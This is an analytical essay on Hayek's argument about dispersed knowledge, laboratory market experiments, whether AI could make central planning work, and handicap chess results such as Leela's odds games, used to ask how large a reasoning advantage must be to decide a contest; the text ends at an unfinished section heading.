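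Hayek accepted that a committee of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. He was more interested in knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which ships would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. Statistics cannot convey such facts to a planner, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a decision. The facts also change constantly, so a planner would have to keep collecting them. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

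The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought he could learn enough from prices. Hayek's example is a shortage of tin. Suppose a mine closes and the price rises from $10 to $12 a kilo. A canning firm that can use aluminium instead, at a cost equivalent to $11, switches to it. An electronics firm whose best substitute would cost $30 keeps buying tin. Neither firm has to know that a mine has closed or what the other's alternatives are, but the remaining tin goes to the firm that would find it harder to replace.

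Hayek did not think such adjustments were ever perfect, but he claimed that nobody had yet designed another system that could make similar use of scattered knowledge.

### Three obstacles for a planner

This argument combines three different obstacles, which need not stand or fall together:

- **Collection:** the facts exist, but the planner does not have them.
- **Processing:** the planner has the facts, but cannot work through them in time.
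- **Discovery:** the facts do not exist until people act, so nobody could have sent them to the planner beforehand.

Better sensors and communications help with collection, and faster computers help with processing. Neither is enough for discovery, which requires someone to try something.

Lange focused on processing information. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* (2026), he later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and suggested that a computer could solve the equations in less than half a second. That would be a good answer if the planner already had the numbers for the equations.

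A chain of 100 shops shows how the obstacles differ. Each morning, every shop chooses which of two products to display, and the right choice depends on a local fact, such as whether the nearby school is closed. The managers know these facts but sometimes draw the wrong conclusion, so they choose correctly 90% of the time. Head office always reasons correctly but relies on the managers' reports, and a false report leads it to choose the wrong product.

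| Head office's situation | Correct choices by head office | Correct choices by managers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of reports are accurate | 95 | 90 |
| 80% of reports are accurate | 80 | 90 |
| 95% are accurate, but it has time for only 60 | 77 | 90 |

Head office does better than the managers only if more than 90% of the reports are accurate. When 80% are accurate, making head office more intelligent would not help, because it already makes no reasoning errors. In the last row, it gets 57 of the 60 shops right and guesses for the other 40, getting 20 right.

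Reports can be wrong because managers are careless or because they have a reason to mislead. For example, a manager who wants more staff may exaggerate how busy the shop is. If the reports are only a garbled copy of what the manager knows, then by Blackwell's theorem an ideal reasoner in the manager's place would do at least as well as head office. Head office's advantage in this example comes entirely from the managers' mistakes.

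Head office can do better when the same fact matters to several shops. Suppose five shops are in a town where a festival may or may not go ahead. If each report is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time, so head office would choose better than the managers despite the poor reports. Reports from the other 99 shops don't help if each fact concerns only one shop.

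Neither the managers nor head office can look up how customers will react to a product that nobody has sold before. They have to discover it through trials. Whoever tries more varied ideas and drops the failures sooner has the advantage. Many decision-makers do not automatically do this better than one, since head office could order a trial in three shops.

### Markets whose traders know only their own values

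Economists cannot easily test Hayek's argument in ordinary markets, because they don't know what each good is worth to each person. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set these values. One buyer might learn privately that she can redeem a token for $10, while a seller learns that supplying one will cost him $4. If they trade at $6, she earns $4 and he earns $2. The total gain is $6 whatever price they agree on. A market's efficiency is the traders' total gain as a percentage of the most they could have gained together.

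Many of these experiments use a double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when the two meet. In *Markets as Economizers of Information* (first published in 1982), Vernon Smith reviewed the laboratory evidence on what he called the Hayek hypothesis. In *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht state it as the prediction that traders will realise a large share of the possible gains even if they are few, know only their own preferences and have nobody to coordinate them. They report that Smith found strong support for it.

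Later theory helps explain why so few traders are enough. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite a theorem under which two active buyers and two active sellers can produce the same result as perfect competition. If one seller asks for too much, the other can undercut him. The theorem assumes that traders have complete information, so it supports the claim that a few traders are enough more directly than the claim that they can know little. Laboratory traders seem to make up for some of their ignorance by trading repeatedly and learning from earlier prices.

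Al-Ubaydli and colleagues also reviewed field experiments, some with professional traders. The results mostly favour Hayek, but experienced traders and wider knowledge of prices sometimes reduced the gains. In another series of laboratory markets, *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* found that prices still reached the competitive level when traders were told everyone's values and costs. Prices consistently failed to reach that level when some traders had market power, the ability to influence prices in their own favour. Competition therefore mattered more in these markets than how much each trader knew.

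These conditions are easy for a market in one respect, because a buyer who knows that a token is worth $10 to her only needs to learn the seller's price. People buying shares in a mining company also need to learn from one another, since each may know something different about how much ore is in the ground.

### When prices pool scattered facts

In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1983; final version published 1988), Plott and Sunder created markets of this harder kind. They ran 11 markets with 8 or 12 student traders each. In each round, the students traded securities whose payout depended on which of three states, x, y or z, the experimenters had selected. If the state was x, half the traders learned that it was not y and the other half that it was not z. No single trader knew the state, but any two with different clues could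 have worked it out if they had been allowed to talk.

Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, explain how prices could reveal a security's true value without the traders talking to each other. Suppose a security pays 50, 240 or 490, all equally likely, and the true value is 50. Traders who know that it isn't 240 expect 270, and those who know that it isn't 490 expect 145. Anyone who knew that it wasn't 50 would expect 365, and would offer more than 270. If nobody does, the traders can infer that nobody has that clue, so the value must be 50 and the price should fall to 50.

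Plott and Sunder compared three arrangements:

| What the traders could buy | Did prices reflect everyone's clues? |
|---|---|
| One security that paid different traders different amounts | No |
| Three securities, each of which paid out in only one state | Yes |
| One security that paid every trader the same amount | Yes |

In the first arrangement, traders cannot tell whether a high bidder has a clue that the security is valuable or receives a larger payout than they do. Separate securities for each state make bids easier to interpret. If half the traders are trying to sell the security that pays only in state y, the others have good reason to think that the state is not y.

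In one market, Plott and Sunder let 12 traders use three securities for nine rounds, then gave the same traders a single security for four more. They measured efficiency on a scale where 0% is the result with no trade and 100% is the best possible result. Median efficiency was 96% with three securities and 27% with one. Inexperience cannot explain the drop, because the traders had more practice by the later rounds. In another market with one security, where all the traders had taken part in earlier markets, efficiency averaged only about 8%. It was negative in several rounds, meaning the securities were allocated less efficiently than if nobody had traded.

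The successes have held up less well than the failures. Corgnet and colleagues repeated the two successful arrangements with 144 students and four times as much data, following the original procedures closely, and did not find the same strong support for information pooling. The published version of their study, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), also tested a market that combined the two helpful features, with a separate security for each state that paid every trader the same amount. Prices in these markets did reflect the pooled clues. Corgnet and colleagues conclude that information pooling is fragile and should be expected only in limited circumstances.

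In Hayek's tin example, a canning firm can respond correctly to a higher price without working out why it rose. This requires less of a market than Plott and Sunder's experiments, in which traders have to infer what other people know. Good evidence that markets work in the first case is therefore only weak evidence that they work in the second.

### Traders that bid at random

In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the people in a double auction with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that bid at random and could not learn, remember or try to make a profit. When the rules barred them from bidding more than a token was worth to them, or selling one for less than it cost, efficiency was close to 100%.

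A smaller market shows how this can happen. Suppose two buyers value a token at $100 and $40, and two sellers have costs of $20 and $70. The best result is one trade between the $100 buyer and the $20 seller, for a gain of $80. Pairs meet at random. Each buyer bids anything from zero up to her value, and each seller asks anything from his cost up to $100.

| Pair that meets | Gain from a trade | Chance that their offers meet |
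|---|---|---|
| $100 buyer and $20 seller | $80 | 40% |
| $100 buyer and $70 seller | $30 | 15% |
| $40 buyer and $20 seller | $20 | 6% |
| $40 buyer and $70 seller | Loss of $30 | 0% |

The most valuable trade is also the most likely, because that pair can agree on the widest range of prices. It comes first about 65% of the time. Otherwise the other two profitable trades both happen, for a total gain of $50. The average gain is about $70, or 87% of the maximum. If the traders could also make offers that lost them money, all four would eventually trade and the total gain would always be $50, or about 63% of the maximum.

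Gode and Sunder attributed this kind of restriction to market discipline. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper, examines their model critically. In most real markets, nothing stops a buyer from paying more than a good is worth to her, so she has to avoid this herself. A program that never trades at a loss therefore has one element of rational behaviour built in. Prices also varied more among the random traders than they do among people, so high efficiency did not mean that the programs had found the right price.

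The experiment still shows that a good overall result is poor evidence that the traders are intelligent. With a rule against trading at a loss, the auction can produce most of the gains from trade without any planning or learning. Shachat and Zhang (2012), in *The Hayek hypothesis and long run competitive equilibrium*, found something similar with human subjects, who made long-run investment decisions with very limited rationality. Repeated decisions in a double auction still led to high efficiency.

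The traders' individual profits may be better evidence of their abilities than the market's efficiency is. If the $100 buyer persuades the $20 seller to accept $25, the buyer earns $75 and the seller earns $5, but the market is as efficient as if they had agreed on $60. A shrewd trader could therefore do very well against random bidders without changing the traders' total profit.

### Could AI do the planner's job?

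Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens the obstacles to both collecting and processing information. Sales records, cameras and transcripts can turn more local knowledge into data, and AI systems can learn patterns from experts that the experts cannot describe. Computers can also process far more information at once than any manager. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

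Their model compares a head office that owns the assets with local managers who own them. When local knowledge cannot be transferred, the managers should be the owners. A café manager who owns her ovens has a stronger reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because that knowledge would still earn her money if she fell out with the franchise. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the balance depends on two numbers. One, λ, is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when head office directs several assets together. The other, α, is the share of an effort's value that a manager could realise without head office. If head office can process K of the firm's N assets, central ownership is better whenever:

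λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 shops and α at 0.2, central ownership is better if head office can handle 50 shops and λ is above about 2.4. If AI lets head office handle all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. Central ownership can sometimes be better below these thresholds too. The formula assumes that head office receives the local knowledge intact, so it does not cover the false reports in the earlier example.

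Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support their prediction with examples from retailing. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers chose what each shop stocked. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These trends began long before today's AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that they may not predict its effects. A chain of shops also still buys from suppliers and competes with rivals at market prices. Its success shows that head office can sometimes replace a manager's judgement, which is much easier than replacing the market.

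The economist Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, doubts that AI could collect and process everything that a market does, and repeats Hayek's point that some knowledge cannot enter into statistics. The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists and is sympathetic to markets, develops this objection with the example of a bank manager. When a business owner asks her for more time to repay a loan, she senses from his posture, his speech and how he has behaved before that something is wrong. A bank could train a model on recordings of such meetings, but someone would have to decide what to record, and might keep the transcript but leave out the handshake.

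This is a good reason to expect gaps in the data, but it does not show that the gaps must matter. Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge raised the same issue. The Cosmos Institute concedes that self-driving cars have learned a skill that Polanyi thought no theory could replace, but replies that driving involves much less interpretation of other people. A bank could test whether that difference is decisive by comparing default rates on loans approved by its managers and loans approved by a model. If the model's loans default no more often, the bank doesn't need to record what its managers learn from a handshake.

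Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge several limits to centralisation. Machines have too little data on many rare situations, and people still read some social cues better. Distance can require local decisions even when every decision-maker is a machine. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act by itself. They expect such exceptions to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though local decisions may keep an advantage in periods of turbulence or innovation.

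The critics' strongest argument is about discovery. Acemoglu reads Hayek as caring about how markets create information as well as how they use it. The Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. The company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach and went ahead. According to the Institute, no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, since people came to want it partly because it existed.

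A planner with all of Sony's surveys would have been misled. But Morita had some evidence, and a better reasoner might have drawn the same conclusion from it. The Walkman was also a success, and to judge whether entrepreneurs discover such things better than a planner would, we would need to know how many products failed after someone ignored the surveys. Still, nobody could be sure how the Walkman would sell until Sony sold it. A planner could run trials too, but it would probably try fewer of the ideas it considered bad, and Morita's idea looked bad to almost everyone else at Sony.

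By contrast, another of the Cosmos Institute's examples involves someone who already had every fact she needed. The economist Israel Kirzner described a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her child, then sees that it is only some marbles in a clear container. She had marbles and containers in her kitchen and could have made one for less than a dollar. Kirzner's point is that having information is different from being alert to what one could do with it, but a more intelligent agent might also have done better with the same information.

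Acemoglu also objects that a planner can be very good at achieving its own goals and still be disastrous for everyone else. This objection does not depend on any of the three obstacles. He argues that Stalin had enough information to prevent the famine of the early 1930s, in which about five million Ukrainians died, but used that information to extract grain.

He also worries that private AI companies could centralise information without any planner, because much of humanity might come to rely on the same model. In the festival town, relying on one model could make the majority of the five shops less accurate. That majority is right 94% of the time only because the managers' errors are independent. If all five managers repeat the answer of one system that is right 80% of the time, the majority is also right 80% of the time.

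### Person, firm or market

The head office in the shop example would beat any of the managers on a reasoning test, but with reports that are 80% accurate, it makes worse decisions than they do. Which is superior depends on whether we compare only their reasoning or also the information each one receives.

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it always belongs to an agent together with its context, such as other agents, language and tools. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb only when all three are properly connected. They conclude that intelligence cannot be compared across agents on a single scale.

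Their analogy supports the weaker conclusion that we can compare agents in a shared setting, much as we compare two batteries by putting each into the same circuit. Gode and Sunder kept the rules of the auction and replaced the people with random programs, which made little difference to efficiency. Plott and Sunder kept the traders and changed the securities, which made a large difference. Each comparison gives a clear answer only for its own setting.

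Those answers may not hold in other kinds of markets. Random bidders can do well when each trader knows what a token is worth, but they could not infer from other traders' bids that a security is worth only 50. How much the traders' intelligence contributes therefore depends on the trading rules, and an examiner who tested them in only one kind of market could badly overrate or underrate that contribution.

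Treating a whole group as the agent causes further difficulties. A firm fits the usual definition of an agent fairly well, because its directors receive information and choose what the firm will do, but nobody chooses what a market will do. An examiner can still score the market, for example on its efficiency, and compare that score with what a planner would achieve. This is easy in the laboratory, because the experimenter assigned every trader's value and cost. In a real economy, the examiner would need to know what everything is worth to everyone, which Hayek thought no single mind could know.

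## How large an advantage in reasoning must be to decide a contest

In the shop example, the head office had unreliable reports and chose worse than its managers, who were right 90% of the time. If the managers had been right only 60% of the time, the head office would have beaten them easily. The main positions first disagree about how large a lead in reasoning must be to outweigh everything else. Someone who ranks agents on one universal scale may expect a large enough lead to decide almost any contest. A reader of Hayek or Polanyi may expect information and experience to remain important however large the lead becomes. Game theorists have calculated the necessary lead for one very simple game, and chess players have measured it by removing pieces from the stronger side.

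### Outguessing a player with limited memory

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the evader wins if they differ. Neither can gain an advantage over an opponent who chooses by tossing the coin. But if the evader follows a pattern over many rounds, a matcher who works it out can win almost every time.

A finite automaton models a player with limited memory. It has a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the player's next move, and the opponent's move then determines which state comes next. For example, an evader with two states could show heads in one and tails in the other, and change state whenever it loses. Against a matcher who always shows heads, it would lose at most one round. More states allow more complicated strategies, so game theorists measure complexity by the number of states.

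In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) proved that in two-player zero-sum games, a player whose automaton is only polynomially larger than its opponent's gains nothing in the limit. "Polynomially larger" means that its number of states grows as a fixed power of the opponent's, such as the square or the cube. In matching pennies, for example, suppose the matcher always has the cube of the evader's number of states, such as 1,000 against 10 or a million against 100. With best play on both sides, the matcher's share of wins still approaches one half as the numbers grow.

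Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that a matcher in matching pennies needs about 2^k states to almost perfectly predict an evader with k states.

| Evader's states | States the matcher needs (roughly) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 million |
| 30 | 1 billion |

Each state the evader adds doubles the number the matcher needs. If both players have three possible moves instead of two, the number rises to about 3^k, or 3.5 billion when k is 20. These figures are illustrations, because the theorem describes what happens as k grows without limit and guarantees nothing at k = 20. When k is large, a matcher with 1.999^k states already wins nearly every round, so the advantage does not appear suddenly at 2^k. Neyman and Spencer left open how quickly it builds up before that.

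Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, sets a stricter goal in the same game, which is to find one matcher that beats every n-state evader in all but a finite number of rounds. His proof shows why the matcher needs so many states. Suppose the evader repeats a secret sequence of 20 moves. To match it forever, the matcher must enter a loop of states that produces the same sequence. There are 52,377 possible sequences, excluding those that only repeat a shorter one and counting those that differ only in their starting point as the same. Each needs its own loop of at least 20 states, so the matcher needs at least 1,047,540 states in total. This minimum holds at n = 20, not only in the limit.

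Makarov also proves that 2^n states multiplied by some polynomial are enough. The polynomial can be large, and for n = 20 his construction may use about 18 trillion states. His automaton plays the best reply to one possible evader and switches to another whenever it loses a round. Ben-Porath had used a similar method that runs through every possible evader, about 2 × 10^59 of them with 20 states. Makarov shortens the list to fewer than 84 million patterns by ignoring what an evader would do after winning a round, because an evader never wins a round against the right reply.

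The matcher needs most of its states because the opponent is unknown. Makarov mentions a well-known result that a matcher needs at most n² states when everything about the evader's automaton is known except its starting state. For n = 20, that is 400 states instead of more than a million.

### What the number of states leaves out

The number of states a machine has measures its memory rather than its reasoning, and the gap between the players is much smaller in bits than in states. The matcher has about a million states, 50,000 times as many as the evader's 20. Recording the current state takes 20 bits for the matcher and 5 for the evader, which is only four times as much memory. The matcher also needs a program or table that gives the right move for each state. This could take far more than 20 bits, but the state count used in the theorems does not include it.

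The evader can also escape prediction by playing at random. In these theorems, players may choose an automaton at random before the game, but the automaton itself is deterministic. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which an automaton can randomise in each state. Under that definition, a one-state evader that tosses a fair coin every round wins about half the rounds against any matcher, however many states the matcher has. This works because neither heads nor tails is a better move in itself, whereas in chess most moves are bad and a player who picks them at random soon loses.

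The length of the contest also matters. Neyman and Spencer did not calculate how many rounds the matcher needs to find the evader's pattern. Neyman had conjectured that if the number of rounds is small compared with k log k, even a matcher with unlimited memory gains nothing in the limit.

### Giving up pieces

When two strong chess players start level, a further gain in skill often doesn't change the result. More than 70% of games between elite grandmasters end in draws, according to Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* (2026), and so do about 95% of correspondence games. Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 classical games of their 2018 world championship match. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, because any careful player can draw against any opponent. At the other extreme, a program that wins every game against an amateur is clearly better, but the size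 of its advantage can't be determined from those results.

A handicap can show the difference in both cases. In chess, the stronger player gives "odds" by removing a knight, a rook or even the queen before the game starts. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses this to explain what it means for Carlsen to be smarter than someone else at chess. He can win with fewer resources, and the larger the gap in ability, the more pieces he must give up to make the game roughly even.

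This lets us measure superiority by counting, without assigning weights to memory, calculation or judgement. But it requires a unit that stays the same from one contest to the next, which chess pieces do not provide.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023, the blogger titotal tried the method on Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of about 3550, and reported the results in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. titotal put their own rating at about 1100, so by Elo's formula they should beat Stockfish about once in 1.3 million games from a level start. With an extra queen, they won nine games out of ten. Against Stockfish without its two bishops, they won about half, though the post describes only four games. Against Stockfish without a rook, they won about 2%, first drawing after some 20 straight defeats and first winning about 30 games later. With an extra knight,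 they lost every game.

titotal won by avoiding serious mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, a pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so a full set is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30. If each side then loses its knights and bishops, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and the amateur's advantage grows from 30% to 50%. Fewer pieces also leave the program with fewer ways to set traps.

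On the same scale, two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, which does not explain why titotal did so much better with the bishops. A rook starts in a corner and may not enter the game until much later. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman values a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8 in the starting position. That makes the two bishops worth 7 and the rook 4, which fits titotal's results better.

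The value of a piece also depends on the player's skill. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a strong master, about 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to a typical eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece or two by accident anyway. A handicap that a master could use to beat Stockfish may therefore help a beginner very little.

### A program that expects mistakes

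titotal concluded that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. Several readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong program for the test. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply as well as possible, and its developers had not prepared it for games that start without a queen. One reader described endgames in which Stockfish moves its king away from the fighting to delay checkmate for as long as possible, which makes the game easier for a human to win.

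Suppose a chess program that is a queen down can choose between a safe move and a trap. Against perfect play, it would lose in 60 moves after the safe move and in 20 after the trap, so it chooses the safe move if it expects perfect replies. But if a human opponent would fall for the trap 40% of the time and would throw away the win only 10% of the time after the safe move, the trap gives the program four times the chance of winning.

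Grandmasters already knew how to play chess without a queen. Commenters on the post mention two who played a series of fast online games, giving away their queen at the start of each. Aman Hambleton still reached a rating of 2100, and Hikaru Nakamura reached 2500.

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned chess by playing against itself, built versions that play for such mistakes. They first used a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. They then trained networks for particular handicaps by having Leela play without a piece against networks that had learned to imitate human players. Kaufman, who tests and runs the programs, says each network trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Training from scratch would have taken millions, so the programs kept most of what Leela had already learned about chess.

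Thinking for longer could still make the program play worse. Joshi (2025) explains why in *Search-contempt*. The longer an ordinary search runs, the more it focuses on the opponent's best replies. It eventually finds the reply that defeats each trap, so the program stops setting traps. Joshi's method examines the opponent's options only briefly and then fixes how often it expects each reply, including mistakes, while it continues to improve the program's own moves. Joshi tested both kinds of search against the same opponent, with the program playing without a queen.

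| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Against human players online, the method added about 150 rating points.

### Results against masters

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that a specially trained Leela network played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, meaning that it started without one of its knights. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. Each player had 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move. The best earlier result by a program giving grandmasters knight odds in serious games was Komodo's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches.

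A rook is a larger handicap, and in November 2025 the team tested it in slow games against players in Jerusalem, with prize money to encourage serious play. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played much faster, on home computers that ran up to 12 games at once. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. A player with a full set of pieces would need a rating of about 2321 to do as well. This figure could be too low, because many of the opponents were teenagers whose ratings may have lagged behind their real strength.

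Even with an extra rook, humans had to play accurately to win the games, which were held on the website Lichess. Every human who won a game had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97%, and some players scored over 90% and lost.

The results are more striking in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes for the whole game. Most of the blitz games in the second row gave each side three minutes, plus two seconds a move.

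| Leela without a rook | Average opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow games in Jerusalem | 2166 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Blitz against top-50 grandmasters | 2714 | 39 | 11 | 9 | 2909 |

*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a blitz match to the chess engine Leela by 14 to 2 with an extra knight and another by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook. With an extra queen he only drew, though that match was played at bullet speed, which is faster than blitz.

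In March 2026 the Leela team offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Several grandmasters and many international masters tried and failed. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so the organisers added a second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, eventually won the prize with an overall score of 20 to 14, despite a losing record on his first day.

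Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves little because players easily overlook things, and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman accepted that the program would perform several hundred rating points lower in slow games, but replied that strong players are hard to recruit for them and that cheating is easier to hide. The two rows of the table suggest a difference of about 600 points. Grandmaster Liang's results with an extra knight against Leela fit this pattern. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives his total as 1 win, 7 draws and 6 losses, and all six losses came in the ten fastest games.

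Thinking time is therefore also a valuable resource. The team estimates that a fair match in slow chess would need an opponent rated about 2400 if Leela gives up a rook and 2600 if it gives up a knight. That 200-point difference is a third of the difference between slow chess and blitz.

### Knowing the opponent

The change is clearest in results at queen odds. titotal, who had a blitz rating of 1200 on Lichess, beat Stockfish nine times out of ten. Kaufman, in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cites a survey of blitz games in which a player needed a Lichess rating of 2607 or 2767, depending on who moved first, to break even with Leela. Conditions differed, but time limits alone are unlikely to explain a gap of at least 1,400 points.

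Leela's advantage came from a model of how people go wrong, not from greater strength in ordinary chess. Stockfish was already far better than any human from a level start. Ordinary ratings do not record this advantage because they come from games in which both sides start level, usually against opponents of similar strength. Joshi's figures support this explanation. A longer search normally makes a program stronger, but lengthening an ordinary search eventually made the program weaker at queen odds.

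The automata theorems support the same conclusion, since a matcher needs far fewer states if it already knows the evader's rule. The advantage in reasoning needed to decide a contest therefore depends partly on how much the stronger side knows about the weaker one beforehand.

A model of the opponent can also be wrong. In Jerusalem, Leela played as if each human were strong enough to score 50% with the extra rook, so when an opening went badly, it often allowed a draw by repetition. Weaker players accepted the draw, while stronger players played on and did worse relative to their ratings. Against opponents rated 2150 or more, Leela performed at a level of 2417, about 100 points above its overall result. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* notes that the training used a model of human players in general, so a program that studied one player's past games might do better.

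Playing for mistakes is also risky. An article on Lichess compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where someone who switches to paper to beat an opponent who keeps playing rock can then lose to scissors. A forum user who had an extra rook against Leela, blocked the position and moved his pieces back and forth drew five of 14 blitz games and lost the other nine. People also learn. One player with a blitz rating of about 2470 lost his first few games at queen odds but, after about 70 games, had won more than half.

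It is less clear whether Leela has learned about people in particular or about weaker players of any kind. Kaufman thinks much of its skill is general. He argues that having 8 pieces against 9 is better than having 4 against 5, whoever the opponent is, so the side with less material should avoid exchanges. In the team's tests, Leela did about equally well against humans and against programs of the same strength. But those programs had learned from human games and probably make human mistakes, so the tests don't show whether Leela's skill is specific to people.

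KataGo's developer describes a way to train a Go program in the general skill of exploiting weaker opponents. In some of KataGo's practice games, one side can search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides know this. The side with more search learns to steer towards positions where its opponent is likely to make mistakes. Because both sides use the same network, a trick that works too well soon stops working, which favours broad strategies over memorised ones. The training did not remove the weakness that let a novice-level program beat KataGo, so a program that has learned to exploit weaker players can still be exploited by one.

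### Two readings of the results

One reading is that resources can outweigh skill. Some handicaps are clearly large enough, since even a beginner could beat a program that had only a king and three pawns. A much smaller handicap can also be enough. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela within about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter explained that a superhuman search is much less useful when there are few moves to search. In slow chess, the best human players can still expect to beat Leela if they are given an extra rook. Blass (2025), who organised the Jerusalem games, reported that the team hopes to change this but accepts that it has not done so yet.

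The other reading is that people underestimated how large a disadvantage skill can overcome. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* estimated the effect of removing the queen from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that inspired Leela. It put AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and a pawn's value at about 200 rating points. Without a queen, AlphaZero would then play at about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. But in blitz, a human now needs a rating of about 2400, close to international master strength, to break even with Leela when it starts without its queen.

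Part of that error disappears in slow games. If the 600-point difference between blitz and slow chess also applied at queen odds, Leela would break even with someone rated about 1800. That is still 300 points above the old estimate and 700 above titotal, but the prediction that a grandmaster would win easily might well hold. No series of slow games at queen odds has tested this.

The two readings are compatible, because the first is about whether a limit exists and the second is about where it lies. titotal showed that Stockfish, a very strong chess program, could not overcome the loss of its queen against an amateur, and was right that a limit must exist somewhere. But it would be a mistake to take Stockfish's limit as the limit for any reasoner, since a better method may still succeed with a handicap that defeated a strong agent.

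Some failures are more conclusive because every chess position has a correct result. A human with an extra queen always wins with perfect play. A participant in the *Queen for Knight challenge* discussion noted that Leela therefore cannot win or even draw unless the human makes a mistake. How large a handicap Leela can overcome depends on how often people make mistakes and how much a better player can do to provoke them. Because a handicap measures both players, a result against humans may not hold against opponents who err less often or in different ways.

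### Why chess is a limited guide

titotal was interested in a larger question, whether people with far more resources could defeat a more intelligent AI. Several readers replied that no chess result could answer it. The board is in full view, the rules are fixed, and the players take turns, so a player who thinks a thousand times faster still gets only one move at a time. Outside chess, a faster agent might act many times before its opponent could respond.

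The side with fewer pieces also has to play. One reader noted that a weaker party with a good plan would normally avoid an open fight. It might hide, look for allies, deceive its opponent or gather resources until the sides were more equal. In chess, a player can make up a deficit only by capturing pieces or promoting a pawn. The wider options outside chess favour the better reasoner, which suggests that handicap chess could understate what intelligence can do.

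Other differences favour the side with more resources. Another reader suggested that a clever attacker could ruin a country by flooding it with forged banknotes, as Germany planned to do to Britain in the Second World War. A third replied that the government could issue new notes and use tax and bank records to restore people's savings. Unlike a chess player, a government that is losing can often change the rules. The better reasoner may also lack facts that its opponents have, as head office did, while in chess both players can see every piece.

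Chess is also a zero-sum game, so extra information cannot hurt a player as it did in the game of Chicken.

The material advantage in chess is the hardest part of the comparison to apply to other contests. Everyone can see that a rook is missing, and a million games have given the Leela team a fair idea of how much that matters at different levels and speeds of play. There is no comparable record for two firms or two armies. To say that one side has 30% more resources, an analyst must decide how to add up money, people, equipment and time, and another analyst could weight them differently and find the other side ahead.

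## What can be known before the outcome

An analyst who compares two firms or two armies may not know which factors belong in the comparison. The second point on which the main positions differ is how far the deciding factors can be known in advance. Some theorists expect a good measure to predict most results, while readers of Hayek and Polanyi expect many of the deciding factors to become known only afterwards. Forecasters can settle part of this disagreement with numbers, because they can measure how much the missing factors matter without knowing what they are.

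### The lead and the spread

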